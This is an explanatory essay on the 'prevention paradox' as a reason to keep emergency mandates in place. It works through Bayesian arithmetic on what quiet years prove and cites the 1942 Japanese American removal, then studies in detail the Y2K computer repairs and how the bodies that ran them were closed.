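# The prevention paradox as an argument for never ending an emergency mandate

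## What the argument says and what a quiet period can show

An emergency mandate gives a body special powers, money or exemptions for as long as a stated threat lasts. For example, a health ministry may gain the right to close schools by decree during an epidemic, or an army may gain the right to move civilians off a coast during a war. Lawmakers normally promise that the mandate will end. Somebody then has to judge when the threat is over, often with little evidence except that the feared disaster has not happened.

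After a quiet period, critics of an emergency body conclude that the danger was small or has passed. Its defenders reply that the danger is as large as ever and that the body's success has hidden it, an idea many people now call the prevention paradox. Sometimes the defenders are right, and ending the mandate brings on the disaster. But a parliament that always accepted their reply would never end a mandate, since each year without a disaster would become a reason for another year of powers. The same problem arises in public health, national security and, more recently, the governance of artificial intelligence. To decide whether to close the body or keep it, parliament needs evidence that could have supported either choice.

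### The argument for continuing

Set out in full, the defenders' case has five premises and a conclusion:

1. A threat exists that could cause a disaster, and the body received its powers in order to prevent that disaster.
2. Since the body started work, the disaster has not happened.
3. It has not happened because the body is at work.
4. The threat persists, and would cause the disaster if the body stopped.
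5. The risk of the disaster outweighs the cost of the mandate.
6. Therefore the body should keep its mandate.

Anyone who grants the five premises has good reason to accept the conclusion, so the argument's weakness is in its premises. A quiet period, meaning a stretch in which the feared disaster does not happen, establishes only premise 2. Premise 3 is a claim about causes, and premise 4 is a forecast about a world without the body, which nobody has seen. Premise 5 is a judgment about costs, and a quiet period has little bearing on it. In public debate, the defenders tend to present premise 2 as if it also established premises 3 and 4.

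Premises 3 and 4 are also separate claims, because a body can deserve all the credit for a quiet period and still have no work left to do. A plumber who replaces a rotten pipe has prevented a flood, but the owner has no reason to keep employing the plumber afterwards.

### Rose's paradox, the preparedness paradox and the believed prophet

The term "prevention paradox" first referred to a different idea. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in 1981 that most cases of a disease can come from people at low risk, because there are so many of them. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. In the figures he used, a mother aged 40 to 44 had about 13 chances in 1,000 of bearing an affected child, and a mother under 30 had fewer than 1 in 1,000. But mothers under 30 had 78% of all babies, so they bore 51% of the affected children, while mothers of 40 and over bore only 13%. *The Swedish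 model of health dialogues*, a 2025 review of a programme against heart disease, makes the same point about its own field, that most new patients come from the group at medium risk because it is much larger than the group at high risk.

Rose concluded that people are hard to persuade to take part in a measure such as wearing seat belts, because it does a whole population a lot of good but offers very little to each person. This conclusion is about motives, not about whether a danger was real or whether a programme should continue. Rose also remarked that success in preventive medicine is a non-event and that grateful patients are few, and the popular sense of "prevention paradox" may have grown from that remark.

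That popular sense is better called the preparedness paradox. People prepare well, little harm follows, and the public concludes that the danger was never serious. A standard example is the dispute over whether the year 2000 computer repairs prevented any harm. The German virologist Christian Drosten called the same effect the "prevention paradox" during the COVID-19 pandemic. The mistake can also change what people do, as when they come to think of a floodplain behind a good levee as dry land and build houses on it.

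The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the idea to politics in *The Prophet’s Paradox*, published on Marginal Revolution in April 2025. The more people believe a prophet's warning, the less credit the prophet gets afterwards, because people act on the warning and prevent the disaster that would have proved it right. Tabarrok asks how much credit the captain of the Titanic would have received for missing the iceberg. He also responds to a critic of his work who had cited the 1980s warnings about ozone loss and skin cancer as a scare that came to nothing. Tabarrok answers that one reason it came to nothing is that governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol and cut the chemicals that destroy ozone.

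Tabarrok worries about too little prevention. Politicians are rewarded for handling emergencies but hardly at all for avoiding them, so they neglect prevention. The abstract of the underlying paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), attributes the poor COVID-19 response to short-sighted voters, bureaucratic gridlock and fear of blame. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) cites one result from the same paper, that the United States entered the pandemic with a severely inadequate national stockpile of protective equipment and with masks rotting in warehouses.

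In the preparedness paradox, the public infers from a quiet period that the danger never existed. The argument for continuing a mandate starts from the same quiet period, but the body holding the mandate infers that the danger is still present. Defenders of a mandate often cite the public's inference as a known error and treat the body's inference as the correction. But people sometimes dismissing a real danger does not show that they are doing so now, and a body facing an imaginary threat could cite the Montreal Protocol as easily as one facing a real threat.

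### Five explanations for the same silence

At least five explanations fit a quiet period.

- The threat was never real. The original alarm rested on a mistake, and the disaster would not have come whatever anyone did.
- The threat has not yet arrived. It is real, but through luck or timing it has not struck, and the body's work has made no difference so far.
- Somebody or something removed the threat. Its source no longer exists, as when an enemy state collapses.
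- Lasting fixes repaired the weakness that the threat would have exploited. The fixes go on working without the people who made them.
- The body is holding the threat down. The danger persists and would return if the work stopped, as the river would return if nobody maintained the levee.

Only the last of these clearly supports keeping the body. If the threat has not yet arrived, there is a case for having some protection ready, but the existing body did not cause the quiet years, and nobody knows whether it could stop the disaster when it came. The body may deserve a great deal of credit for removing the threat or repairing the weakness, but either is a reason to close it. Real cases can combine these explanations. A programme might have repaired nine tenths of a weakness and still be containing the rest, which would justify a much smaller body than the one that did the repairs.

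All five accounts predict a quiet period, four of them with near certainty, so observing one does little to show which is right. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning* that evidence is essentially comparative. When hypotheses only make an observation more or less probable, the observation can favour one over another, but it cannot confirm or disconfirm any of them alone. A defender's claim that the quiet fits their account therefore means very little until we compare how well it fits the others. Separating the five requires observations on which their predictions differ. An engineer can inspect the repairs, and investigators can look for the source of the threat. A comparison group of places or people without the protection would show what happens in its absence. So would a withdrawal test, in which the body stops part of its work and watches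 whether the danger returns.

### What ten quiet years are worth

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, quantifies how weak the evidence from a protected quiet period is. Each explanation's new probability is its probability before the observation multiplied by the probability of the observation if that explanation were true, scaled so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

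To keep the sums short, suppose there are only two possibilities. Either the body is holding down a real threat, or there is no threat (it never existed, or it has gone). Start at 50% for each. Suppose that a real threat would cause a disaster in 20% of years if nobody resisted it, and that the body prevents 95% of those disasters. Under protection, then, the yearly chance of disaster is 1%, and the chance of ten quiet years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. If there is no threat, ten quiet years are certain. The new probability that the body is holding down a real threat is

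(0.5 × 0.904) ÷ (0.5 × 0.904 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475.

A decade without a disaster has moved the figure from 50% to 47.5%. Anyone who began undecided should still be undecided.

The ten quiet years could instead come from places without the body, such as ten provinces that each went one year without protection. That would be ten unit-years, where a unit-year is one place watched for one year. If the threat were real, the probability that all ten would be quiet is 0.8^10, or about 0.107. With 0.107 in place of 0.904, the probability of a real threat falls from 50% to 9.7%. It would take about 222 quiet years with protection to lower it as much.

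This reasoning requires that the unprotected places face the same danger as the protected ones, since a quiet year in a province that no enemy would attack is no evidence about the danger elsewhere. The unit-years must also be independent. If a single enemy would strike all ten provinces or none, ten provinces in one year count as one observation, and the probability falls only to 44.4%.

The result also depends heavily on how good the body is at its job, as the same sum shows with other rates of prevention.

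| Share of disasters the body prevents | Yearly chance of disaster with the body | Probability of a real threat after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 9.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 25.9% |
| 80% | 4% | 39.9% |
| 95% | 1% | 47.5% |
| All | 0% | 50% |

The more effective the body is at prevention, the less a quiet period shows about whether the threat still exists. If prevention is perfect, even a long quiet period shows nothing about this. A body that claims near-total success therefore implicitly concedes that it can't cite the quiet years as a sign of continuing danger. The 20% and the 95% are also inputs that can't both be estimated from a quiet period under protection, and disputes about real mandates are usually about those numbers.

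Sober concludes that the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is strictly false but often harmless. If a hypothesis made some piece of evidence very likely, failing to find that evidence counts heavily against it. If the evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway, its absence counts against the hypothesis so little that people can usually ignore it. The geologist Dugald Bell, whom a colleague credited with the saying in 1895, did not apply it to every case. Two years later he argued that the sea had never covered the land during the ice age, because it would have left traces in innumerable places and had not. Ten quiet years without protection resemble Bell's missing traces, but ten quiet years under a mandate are weaker evidence that the danger has passed, because the mandate may have prevented the harm that would have revealed it.

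### Why silence cannot be a sign of danger

A drop from 50% to 47.5% is tiny, but its direction matters because people who argue for continuing the mandate often hint, wrongly, that the silence is itself ominous. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on probability, states the general rule: the probability a person assigns now must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to assign after looking, each weighted by how likely it is. If one possible result would raise the probability, the other must lower it.

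The ten-year example follows this rule. At the start, the chance of a disaster during the decade despite the body is 4.8%. Since a disaster is impossible without a threat, seeing one would raise the probability of a real threat from 50% to 100%. The chance of no disaster is 95.2%, and a decade without one would lower that probability to 47.5%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 50%, the starting probability, because the large rise is unlikely and the small fall is likely. Someone who would treat a disaster as proof of the threat therefore cannot also treat the lack of one as support for it.

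People have made this mistake with serious consequences. In February 1942 President Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, under which the US Army removed Japanese immigrants and their American-born children from the West Coast. Nobody had found any sabotage there. Congressmen who held hearings on the coast that month took the calm itself as a sign that people loyal to Japan were waiting for a raid or an invasion to begin, according to the National Park Service's *Exclusion and Evacuation*, a chapter of a federal commission's later report. General John DeWitt, who commanded the region, conceded in his recommendation for the removal that no sabotage had taken place, according to another chapter from the National Park Service. The National Archives' *Personal Justice Denied*, from the same commission, quotes the newspaper columnist Westbrook Pegler, who wanted the Japanese in California under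 armed guard "and to hell with habeas corpus until the danger is over". (Habeas corpus is the right to have a court review one's detention.) Pegler's wording set an end to the emergency, but people who took calm as a sign of a coming attack could never conclude from continued calm that the danger was over.

Suppose the congressmen's theory were changed so that the supposed plotters were certain to do nothing before an invasion. Silence would then be no evidence against a plot, but it would be no evidence for one either, because silence is equally certain if there are no plotters. The congressmen did have one piece of outside support. Navy Secretary Frank Knox had said in December that local sabotage substantially helped the attack on Pearl Harbor. His claim would have been evidence of a kind if true, but it was false, and the quiet on the West Coast gave it no support. J. Edgar Hoover, the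 director of the FBI, told the Attorney General on 3 February that the demand for mass removal rested mainly on public and political pressure, not on facts.

The argument for continuing therefore fails as a proof, but it is a fair warning against declaring the danger over after ten quiet years under protection. Those years move the odds by only two and a half points, which is too little to settle the matter.

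### Falsifiability

A second complaint about the argument is that, over time, people use it to keep the mandate going whatever happens. In a quiet year, the body says that its work is keeping the disaster away. After a disaster, it says that the threat has proved worse than anyone feared and asks for more powers.

The philosopher of science Karl Popper considered this pattern the mark of an unscientific theory. He argued that some possible observation must be able to contradict a theory for it to be scientific. His favourite example of a theory that failed this test came from the psychologist Alfred Adler, whose theory of inferiority feelings could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water and a man who drowns trying to save one. An explanation that fits every outcome gives no reason to expect one outcome over another.

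Yudkowsky takes an older example from Friedrich Spee, a German priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A wicked life was taken as proof of the accused woman's guilt, and so was a good one, because witches were said to try to seem virtuous. Spee sat through many trials, so he heard both arguments. Someone who attended just one trial would have heard only one of them, and it might have sounded sensible. The public is in a similar position with an emergency body, because it hears in quiet years that the quiet justifies the mandate and in bad years that the disaster does, but seldom hears both arguments together.

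As it stands, though, Popper's test is too strict to apply to threats. A claim such as "without us there is a 20% chance of disaster each year" forbids nothing, since it allows ten quiet years or even fifty. Popper himself thought scientists should adopt something like a working rule of treating a hypothesis as refuted when it makes what they observed improbable enough. Sober rejects the inference, because a hypothesis can be probable even if it makes what was observed very improbable. Suppose strong outside evidence had put the probability of the threat at 99%. If the threat were real, ten unprotected quiet years would have a probability of about 11%, yet observing them would lower the 99% only to 91%.

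Popper's demand is still useful as a matter of procedure. A body that wants to keep its mandate should say in advance what it would expect to observe if the threat were gone but not if the body were suppressing it. A quiet period does not qualify, because it would be expected in both cases. If the body can name no such observation, nothing it sees can support its case for continuing, and lawmakers should treat its confidence as evidence about the body, not the threat.

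### When a quiet record does support the body

The defenders have a better reply than the one in premise 3. Sometimes people know that a threat is real from evidence other than the quiet period. If a gauge upstream shows the river three metres above the streets and the streets are dry, the levee is working. The dry streets are excellent evidence of that, but the evidence of the danger comes from the gauge.

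The result is different if the threat is known to be real and would strike in 20% of unprotected years, but there is a 50% chance that the body prevents 95% of disasters and a 50% chance that it is useless. Ten quiet years have a probability of 0.904 if the body works and 0.107 if it does not, so they raise the probability that it works from 50% to 89%. The decade is therefore strong evidence about the body, even though it was nearly worthless as evidence about the threat. Under the same assumptions, a decade with at least one disaster would cut the probability that the body works from 50% to just under 10%. A body that claims credit for quiet years therefore has to accept losing credit after a disaster, and cannot simply present the disaster as a reason for more powers.

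Often people are unsure both whether the threat is real and whether the body works, and a quiet period can then give defenders and critics some support each. Suppose three possibilities start out equally likely: there is no threat; there is a threat and the body prevents 95% of disasters; or there is a threat and the body is useless. After ten quiet years, their probabilities are 49.7%, 45.0% and 5.3%. The probability that a threat exists has fallen from 66.7% to 50.3%, as it must, but the probability that the threat is real and the body is preventing disasters has risen from 33.3% to 45.0%. A defender can honestly report that rise. It comes entirely from the reduced probability that the threat is real and the body useless, and the critics' explanation, that there is no threat, has gained even more, rising from 33.3% to 49.7%.

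So the reply is only as good as the independent knowledge behind it, and that knowledge goes out of date. A gauge reading from ten years ago does not show that the river is high today. Ozone is a relatively easy case, because scientists can keep measuring the chemicals and the ozone layer regardless of how many skin cancers occur. Where the only independent evidence dates from the start of the emergency, a long quiet period may show that the body did its job well, but not whether the threat is now held down, repaired or gone.

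## The year 2000 computer repairs and the closing of the bodies that ran them

The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is probably the best-known disaster that never happened. It is easier to study than most threats because engineers could look for faults in computer code and chips, repair them and test the repairs before the date arrived. Their work provides evidence about the danger that does not depend on how little went wrong afterward. The American officials who ran the repair effort took credit for that outcome, then closed their offices within five months.

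### The fault and the repairs

Programmers in the early decades of computing saved scarce memory by storing the year as two digits, so that 98 stood for 1998. Such a program would treat 00 as 1900. On 1 January 2000, a program that calculated age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year would give the age of someone born in 1960 as minus 60. Payrolls, pensions, interest payments and expiry dates all depended on similar calculations.

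Some errors were due well before the new year, because programs also handle future dates. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) gives an example in *The Millennium Bug*. In 1986 he was in charge of communications security at a clearing bank that was installing an accounting package with two-digit years. His manager worked out that 180-day deposits would break 180 days before the millennium, 90-day deposits 90 days before, and ordinary current accounts at the millennium. Senior management answered that the board had approved the plan and it could not be changed. The manager resigned a few months later, and the bank eventually spent a fortune on the repair.

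The best way to fix a system, according to The Conversation, was to store the year as four digits. If the system had too little memory for that, a programmer could make it read 00 to 50 as years in the 2000s and 51 to 99 as years in the 1900s, a method called windowing. If the fault was in the hardware, the owner had to replace it. Some owners set the machine's clock back a few years and put up with the wrong date. Windowing and clock changes were quick but only postponed the problem.

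American government and business spent about $100 billion on the repairs, including $8.5 billion in federal spending, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Estimates of worldwide spending ranged from about $200 billion to $500 billion or more, and nobody kept accounts good enough to show which was right.

Computer owners were responsible for most of the repairs, and governments set up temporary bodies to speed up the work. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, and in April the Senate created its special committee. Congress voted $3.35 billion in emergency funds and limited the legal liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith. The administration also built a $50 million Information Coordination Center to collect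 reports from government and industry as the date changed. Together these measures amounted to an emergency mandate, though the government relied more on money and persuasion than on power.

In May 1997, only 21% of the mission-critical systems (those an agency needs to do its job) in 24 major federal departments and agencies could handle the new date. By December 1999, 99.9% could, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

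### What went wrong in 2000

By the end of February, the Senate committee knew of hundreds of faults from the rollover, but owners had corrected most of them quickly and none had caused serious disruption. A bank's transfer system delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down because they read the date as 1 January 1900. The Defense Department could not process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems and relied on backup procedures until 3 January. An airport system that warns of dangerous wind shifts failed at eight sites for about two hours, which GAO thought could have affected flights in severe weather.

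A much more harmful fault occurred at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, which ran a prenatal screening service. Its software miscalculated mothers' ages from 4 January 2000 until a routine audit found the error on 24 May. The service told 150 women that they were at low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome when they were at high risk. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that four women gave birth to babies with the condition and two others decided belatedly to have abortions. Staff had noticed that the results looked odd but assumed that a different mix of women was coming through. The official inquiry blamed overconfidence caused by the service's earlier success.

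In February, the hospital's staff would probably have said that the date change had gone well. Some of the other places around the world that reported no problems had also just not noticed them yet, and nobody knows how many.

### Quiggin's case that most of the money was wasted

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that most spending on Y2K repairs did no good. He had said much the same in newspaper articles in 1999, before the outcome was known. His main evidence comes from countries and organisations that did less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians confined their repairs to critical systems. Eastern Europe and poorer countries did even less. A British task force told travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to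 withdraw all but essential embassy staff from some of the unprepared countries. When the date came, those countries were fine, and so were the schools and small firms in English-speaking countries that had done little or nothing.

The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, as programs began to handle dates in 2000 and organisations entered their 2000 financial year. Nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so Quiggin concluded that the best forecast for critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even if owners made no further repairs.

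Suppose each serious failure had a 35% chance of occurring in 1999, independently of the others. If ten were coming, the chance that none would occur in 1999 is 0.65^10, or about 1.3%. If only one was coming, the chance is 65%. A quiet 1999 was therefore strong evidence against a large wave of failures in the systems as they then stood.

However, many of those systems had been under repair for years by 1999, and owners had good reason to start with the ones that would fail first. The quiet year supports Quiggin's view that people could have stopped, or at least slowed, repairs in mid-1999, but it cannot show that the repairs of the previous few years were unnecessary. It was also weak evidence about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and medical devices, because Gartner expected their faults to cluster at the rollover.

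Quiggin would have preferred to "fix on failure" for most systems, leaving each one alone until it went wrong and then repairing it, as organisations do with most software faults. He made an exception for a few mission-critical systems that must run continuously, such as aircraft navigation.

Quiggin argues that sensible organisations spent so much because the people deciding had lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would get little thanks if it saved money, and would take the blame if anything broke. In the United States and other English-speaking countries, the firm might also face a lawsuit, and juries dislike companies that ignore a known risk. Recommending that everything be repaired carried almost no risk for the manager, since a lack of problems "could always be attributed to the success of the remediation program".

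Koskinen described the same incentive when he defended the spending in an interview of 18 January 2000, which appears in the National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000). He remarked that no company could excuse a major failure in the first week of January by pointing to the money it had saved. This also supports Quiggin's argument, because a manager in that position would buy the repairs whether or not they were worth the price.

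Quiggin's sentence describes people using the argument for continuing a programme to justify starting one before the danger date. If managers know in advance that they can credit any quiet to the programme, the prospect of quiet gives them no reason to make the programme smaller. That does not prove the programme was too large, because managers facing a real catastrophe would have the same incentives. The only way to tell whether the danger was real is to examine the machines.

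Quiggin suggested appointing official sceptics to argue against a consensus. His model was the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", whose job was to collect the evidence against people proposed for sainthood. Pope John Paul II abolished the office in 1983 and then created more saints than all his predecessors since the 16th century combined.

### Whether Italy really went without protection

Defenders of the Y2K effort say that Italy and the others were not a true comparison group, because they too were protected.

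A great deal of repair happened at the last minute. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated the work countries did in November and December 1999. Latecomers could move fast because early starters had already built the tools and made the mistakes. Repairing business software cost an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and automated tools later cut this to a few pennies, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating office under United Nations auspices. Early testing had also shown what didn't need checking. For example, engineers spent about a year checking lifts and found no problem, so a country that started in 1999 could ignore its lifts.

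Another reason is that repair work organised in one country also protected others, which did not have to organise it themselves. Software companies released their fixes worldwide, and The Conversation gives this as the answer to people who cite South Korea or Russia. Multinational companies repaired their foreign plants and pressed their host countries to prepare.

Quiggin found this hard to reconcile with the official account, in which safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices. He also asked why Australia had not waited and borrowed other people's work, as Italy had. The answer depends on the size of the system. Somebody had to do the early work that everyone else borrowed. A big bank with millions of lines of its own code could not have waited until 1999 either, since the US government started its coordinated effort in 1995 and was still working as fast as it could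 in mid-1999. A small Australian firm running ordinary packaged software could have waited. Italy's borrowing is therefore consistent with the need for some organisations to start early, but it weakens the case for the campaign to get everyone else to do so.

Many organisations abroad also set their clocks back. The Senate committee believed that most foreign fixes were of this kind and that the systems would eventually need proper repairs. Some failures abroad were therefore only postponed. But if turning back a clock was enough to get a machine through the new year, its owner did not need an expensive repair by then.

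Koskinen and others add that many countries depended less on computers. Much of the world's electricity and telephone equipment still ran on analogue controls, which did not use dates. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that if the official story were right, the countries with the oldest computers should have suffered most, because the fault was most common in old mainframe programs.

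The International Y2K Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries using an index adjusted for the number of automated systems in each. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The center used it to argue that countries differed less than critics supposed, and that those more dependent on computers had spent more. But the index already adjusts for the number of systems, so having fewer computers cannot by itself explain a 159-fold gap. Either the center's other explanations, that late starters paid less and that some countries' costs were less visible, account for much of the difference, or some countries did far less work per system without serious problems as a result.

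Many faults never became public because companies and governments had no reason to disclose them. On the international center's official website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries.

The Senate committee collected a long list of faults from news services and other sources but could not verify each one. In Italy, computer systems failed at courthouses in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari lost its data for 1999, and about 20 small-town governments had problems. In France, more than 15% of small businesses reportedly had problems with their finance, personnel or production systems. These reports suggest that the unprepared did have some problems, but nearly all were faults that an office could live with for a few days. A failure big enough to close a national bank or black out a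 region would have been very hard to hide.

Another defence accepts the comparison but holds that it is irrelevant. The market research company IDC estimated that the world had overspent by $70 billion, about a fifth of its estimate of total spending. Barton's *Y2K 'hype' cost billions say researchers* reports that Basil Logan, the chairman of New Zealand's Y2K commission, replied that this was like complaining about a fire insurance premium because the house had not burned down. Logan is right that people should judge a precaution by what they knew when they paid for it. But spending should fall once inspections show that the risk is lower, as they were doing by late 1999.

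### What engineers found before the date

Anderson finished his paper on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the rollover, so he could not have based his argument on how quietly it passed. He had been worried at first, and the possibility of chaos was one reason he bought a secluded country house with a wood stove and a well in 1996. In July 1998 he told colleagues at Cambridge that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption, a 60% chance of indirect trouble from business failures overseas, and a 20% chance of no measurable damage to the economy.

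The university then had its departments list all their systems. Cambridge has more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which between them treat patients, run particle accelerators, fly aircraft and rent out rooms, so Anderson considered them a fair stand-in for small and medium-sized businesses. Most systems were fine, and he sorted the faulty ones into five groups:

- Systems that somebody could put right by resetting the date by hand in January. Most were personal computers.
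- Systems whose failure did not matter to their users, such as a heart recorder that would stamp the wrong date on a tape that doctors read straight away.
- Home-made scientific instruments whose failure would inconvenience only the researchers who had built them.
- Systems that would have failed without a software patch, for which the supplier had delivered one in time. These included all the major capital equipment at risk.
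- Systems that would fail and that nobody could patch, so the university replaced them. They included several radiation counters, two building access systems and three burglar alarms.

Anderson found nothing in the last group that would have caused a catastrophe if the university had waited until January to fix it. If an electronic lock failed, for example, somebody could fit a metal one in half an hour. He concluded that most of the effort had been wasted, and that the average small business owner who did nothing had probably acted rationally.

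This is much better evidence than a quiet January, because Anderson described what each fault would do if nobody repaired it. But he set aside the expensive equipment that suppliers had already patched, so his conclusion depends partly on other people's repairs. His workarounds also require somebody to notice the failure, which is easy with a broken lock but harder with software like Sheffield's, which went on printing plausible results.

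Tests of embedded chips gave even stronger evidence for the same conclusion. These chips had caused the worst fears because nobody could check them all, and Koskinen put their number at 30 to 50 billion. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% would fail, according to the Senate committee. By the last quarter of 1999, test results had reduced the estimate to 0.001%. For Koskinen's range, that lowers the expected failures from at least 600 million to at most 500,000. Many of the remaining faults would not have stopped the equipment. The chips in airport runway lights, for instance, were unaffected by the date, and the problem was in the control system that switched the lights on and off. In power and telephone equipment, a chip "failure" often meant that managers got wrong information while the service continued.

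Repairs cannot explain this fall, because a chip that works when tested unmodified was never a danger. The fear was reasonable in 1998, when nobody had good data, and only testing could remove it. But it is hard to defend the money spent after those results came in on replacing ordinary equipment because of its chips.

There is stronger evidence that large software systems needed repair. In the National Communications System interview, Koskinen said Los Angeles County had checked thousands of its systems and estimated that about 60% would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay benefits or its own staff. Koskinen may have had reason to exaggerate to defend his programme, and the county to defend its budget. But the estimate came from examining the systems, and it fits what Anderson's manager found at the bank in 1986, before there was a Y2K programme to defend. Despite his doubts about small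 firms, Anderson thought in December 1999 that a big company might collapse because it had not fixed its central systems in time.

The faults of January 2000 also allow a cleaner comparison than the one between countries, because some users of a program had installed the fix and others had not. Shops that had skipped a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged some customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had not upgraded its accounts package could not access any of its accounting records. Medicare's contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, and officials traced most of them to providers that had not upgraded, according to GAO. These cases show that the fault was real, that the fixes worked, and that going without them was a nuisance for these businesses.

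### Which repairs were worth making

Comparing countries shows almost nothing about the big systems on which banks, payrolls and benefits depend. The world's major banks had been repairing theirs for years, and even Italy worked on its critical systems, so there was no group without repairs to observe. What engineers found in the code makes a good case for those repairs. Quiggin, the best-known critic, accepted in reply to readers of *Y2K*, a blog post he wrote 25 years after the event, that the problem was a big deal for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and that the repairs were a success.

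For small firms, schools and ordinary offices, the evidence mostly favours Quiggin. Places that did little repair work had few problems, as Cambridge's survey had predicted, and users who skipped their upgrades suffered mild, temporary faults. The President's Council noted in its final report that over 70% of companies had had Y2K glitches before the date, almost all without the public noticing. The council offered this to explain why small firms had reported so few problems. Quiggin reads it as proof that fix on failure worked for them, and he seems to be right.

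Fix on failure is suitable only when the failure is visible, can be repaired quickly, and does little damage in the meantime. A double charge on a credit card meets all three conditions. The Sheffield software met none of them, except perhaps speed of repair. It was not a continuous real-time system or an obvious choice for a list of critical systems. A sensible rule would have put such software in the same class as the banks' systems, or at least required someone to check its output against known cases in the first week of January.

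None of this shows how much of the $100 billion was wasted. Nobody worked out how the money was divided between large critical systems and everything else, which one would need to know to say, as Quiggin does, that most of it was wasted. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, and its 17-page report did not compare costs and benefits. Some of the money also bought equipment that owners had planned to buy within two or three years anyway, so its true cost was only that of buying early. At least two things explain why little went wrong. Engineers had repaired the big systems, and most of the chips had never been dangerous. Either one meant that an emergency body had little left to do.

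### How the bodies closed

The officials in charge believed that their work had prevented a disaster. The Senate committee subtitled its final report "Crisis Averted" and judged that all the spending had been necessary. It disbanded on 29 February 2000, the day it published the report, as its charter required. The International Y2K Cooperation Center planned to close the next day. The President's Council waited until the leap day had passed, because some programs might not recognise 29 February 2000 as a date. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* describes it packing its boxes with its last job done. According to The IT Law Wiki, the council issued a final report on 29 March and ended on 31 March.

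The Y2K bodies closed while faults were still expected. Gartner had predicted that problems would peak in the middle of 2000 and that a few would linger into 2003. The Senate committee expected minor nuisances for the rest of the year and knew that many temporary fixes still needed replacing. It closed anyway because it expected no major problems and the computers' owners could deal with minor ones. An ordinary hospital audit, rather than a Y2K body, caught the Sheffield error in May.

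The bodies were easy to close partly because everybody had known for years when the threat would arrive, and a few weeks after that date nobody could argue that the danger was still building. The repairs also kept working without the people who had organised them. The Senate had written an end into its committee's charter, and another owner was already waiting for much of the coordination center's equipment. Dorobek reported in *Security advocates find it tough to ride Y2K coattails* that Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the committee, said it had been exceptional in part because a deadline drove it.

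### The attempt to give the center a new threat

Only the Information Coordination Center had defenders. Richard Clarke, the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism, wanted to turn it into a base for rebuilding computer systems after a cyberattack, and Bennett supported him. They had reason to worry, since denial-of-service attacks in February 2000 had flooded websites that millions of Americans used. AT&T, Cisco and KPMG, which had helped to build the center, offered to pay for its operations for a year if the government paid to host it.

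The Office of Management and Budget refused and dismantled the center in May. Britt and Dorobek's *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* reports that Sally Katzen, counselor to the office's director, said the administration had conceived the center only for Y2K and had planned from the beginning to close it after the leap day. The president's budget already assumed that the Federal Emergency Management Agency would get the equipment. Katzen called the center a fabulous success, but described cybersecurity as "a different phenomenon" and much more challenging. Dorobek's *Y2K center director laments what might have been* quotes the center's director, the retired general Peter Kind, as saying in June that the government had missed a "golden opportunity".

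The whole case for keeping the center open was that it was needed against a new threat. Nobody in this dispute claimed that it was still needed to hold back the year 2000 fault. Relying on a new threat is not dishonest, but it requires a new argument, because a body that dealt with one danger is not necessarily the right body for another. Unlike a date fault, which strikes on a known day and does not react to the people repairing it, attackers choose their own time and change their methods.

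The center had also done less than its supporters suggested. Its 175 to 200 staff gathered reports and stood ready to coordinate a response, while other people did the repairs. No major disruption occurred, so the staff never had to manage one. An AT&T manager said the center had proved its ability to be flexible "in the face of potentially deteriorating conditions", but conditions had not deteriorated. The quiet rollover was good evidence that the engineers' repairs had worked, but very weak evidence of how the center would perform in a crisis.

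The center had brought together agencies and companies that did not normally cooperate, and critics of the closure reasonably feared that those relationships would be lost without a place to meet. One senior administration official called the decision shortsighted. Katzen answered that the value had been in the partnerships, which did not depend on "real estate, swivel chairs and modular desks". She said she had asked the three companies which functions they wanted and what they could contribute, and was still waiting to hear back.

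A cybersecurity center would also have had no natural closing date, because computer attacks have no equivalent of 1 January 2000. A body created for a single night would have become permanent without anyone voting for that. Bennett was more open about the future of his own Y2K committee. He let the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, choose between replacing it with a new technology committee, giving its duties to an existing committee, or disbanding it and deciding later. Other committees feared losing jurisdiction, and Bennett admitted that Lott was "justifiably suspicious" of adding another.

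Some of the useful work still moved to the new problem. The government's standing office for coordinating emergency telecommunications had built a database where phone companies around the world could report Y2K faults, anonymously if they wished. On 1 March 2000 that office also became a center for sharing information about threats to telephone networks and began adapting the database to receive reports of intrusions, according to the National Communications System. The emergency management agency got 300 computers, 12 videoconferencing systems and 16 flat-screen monitors, which it used to replace or upgrade equipment in its offices around the country.

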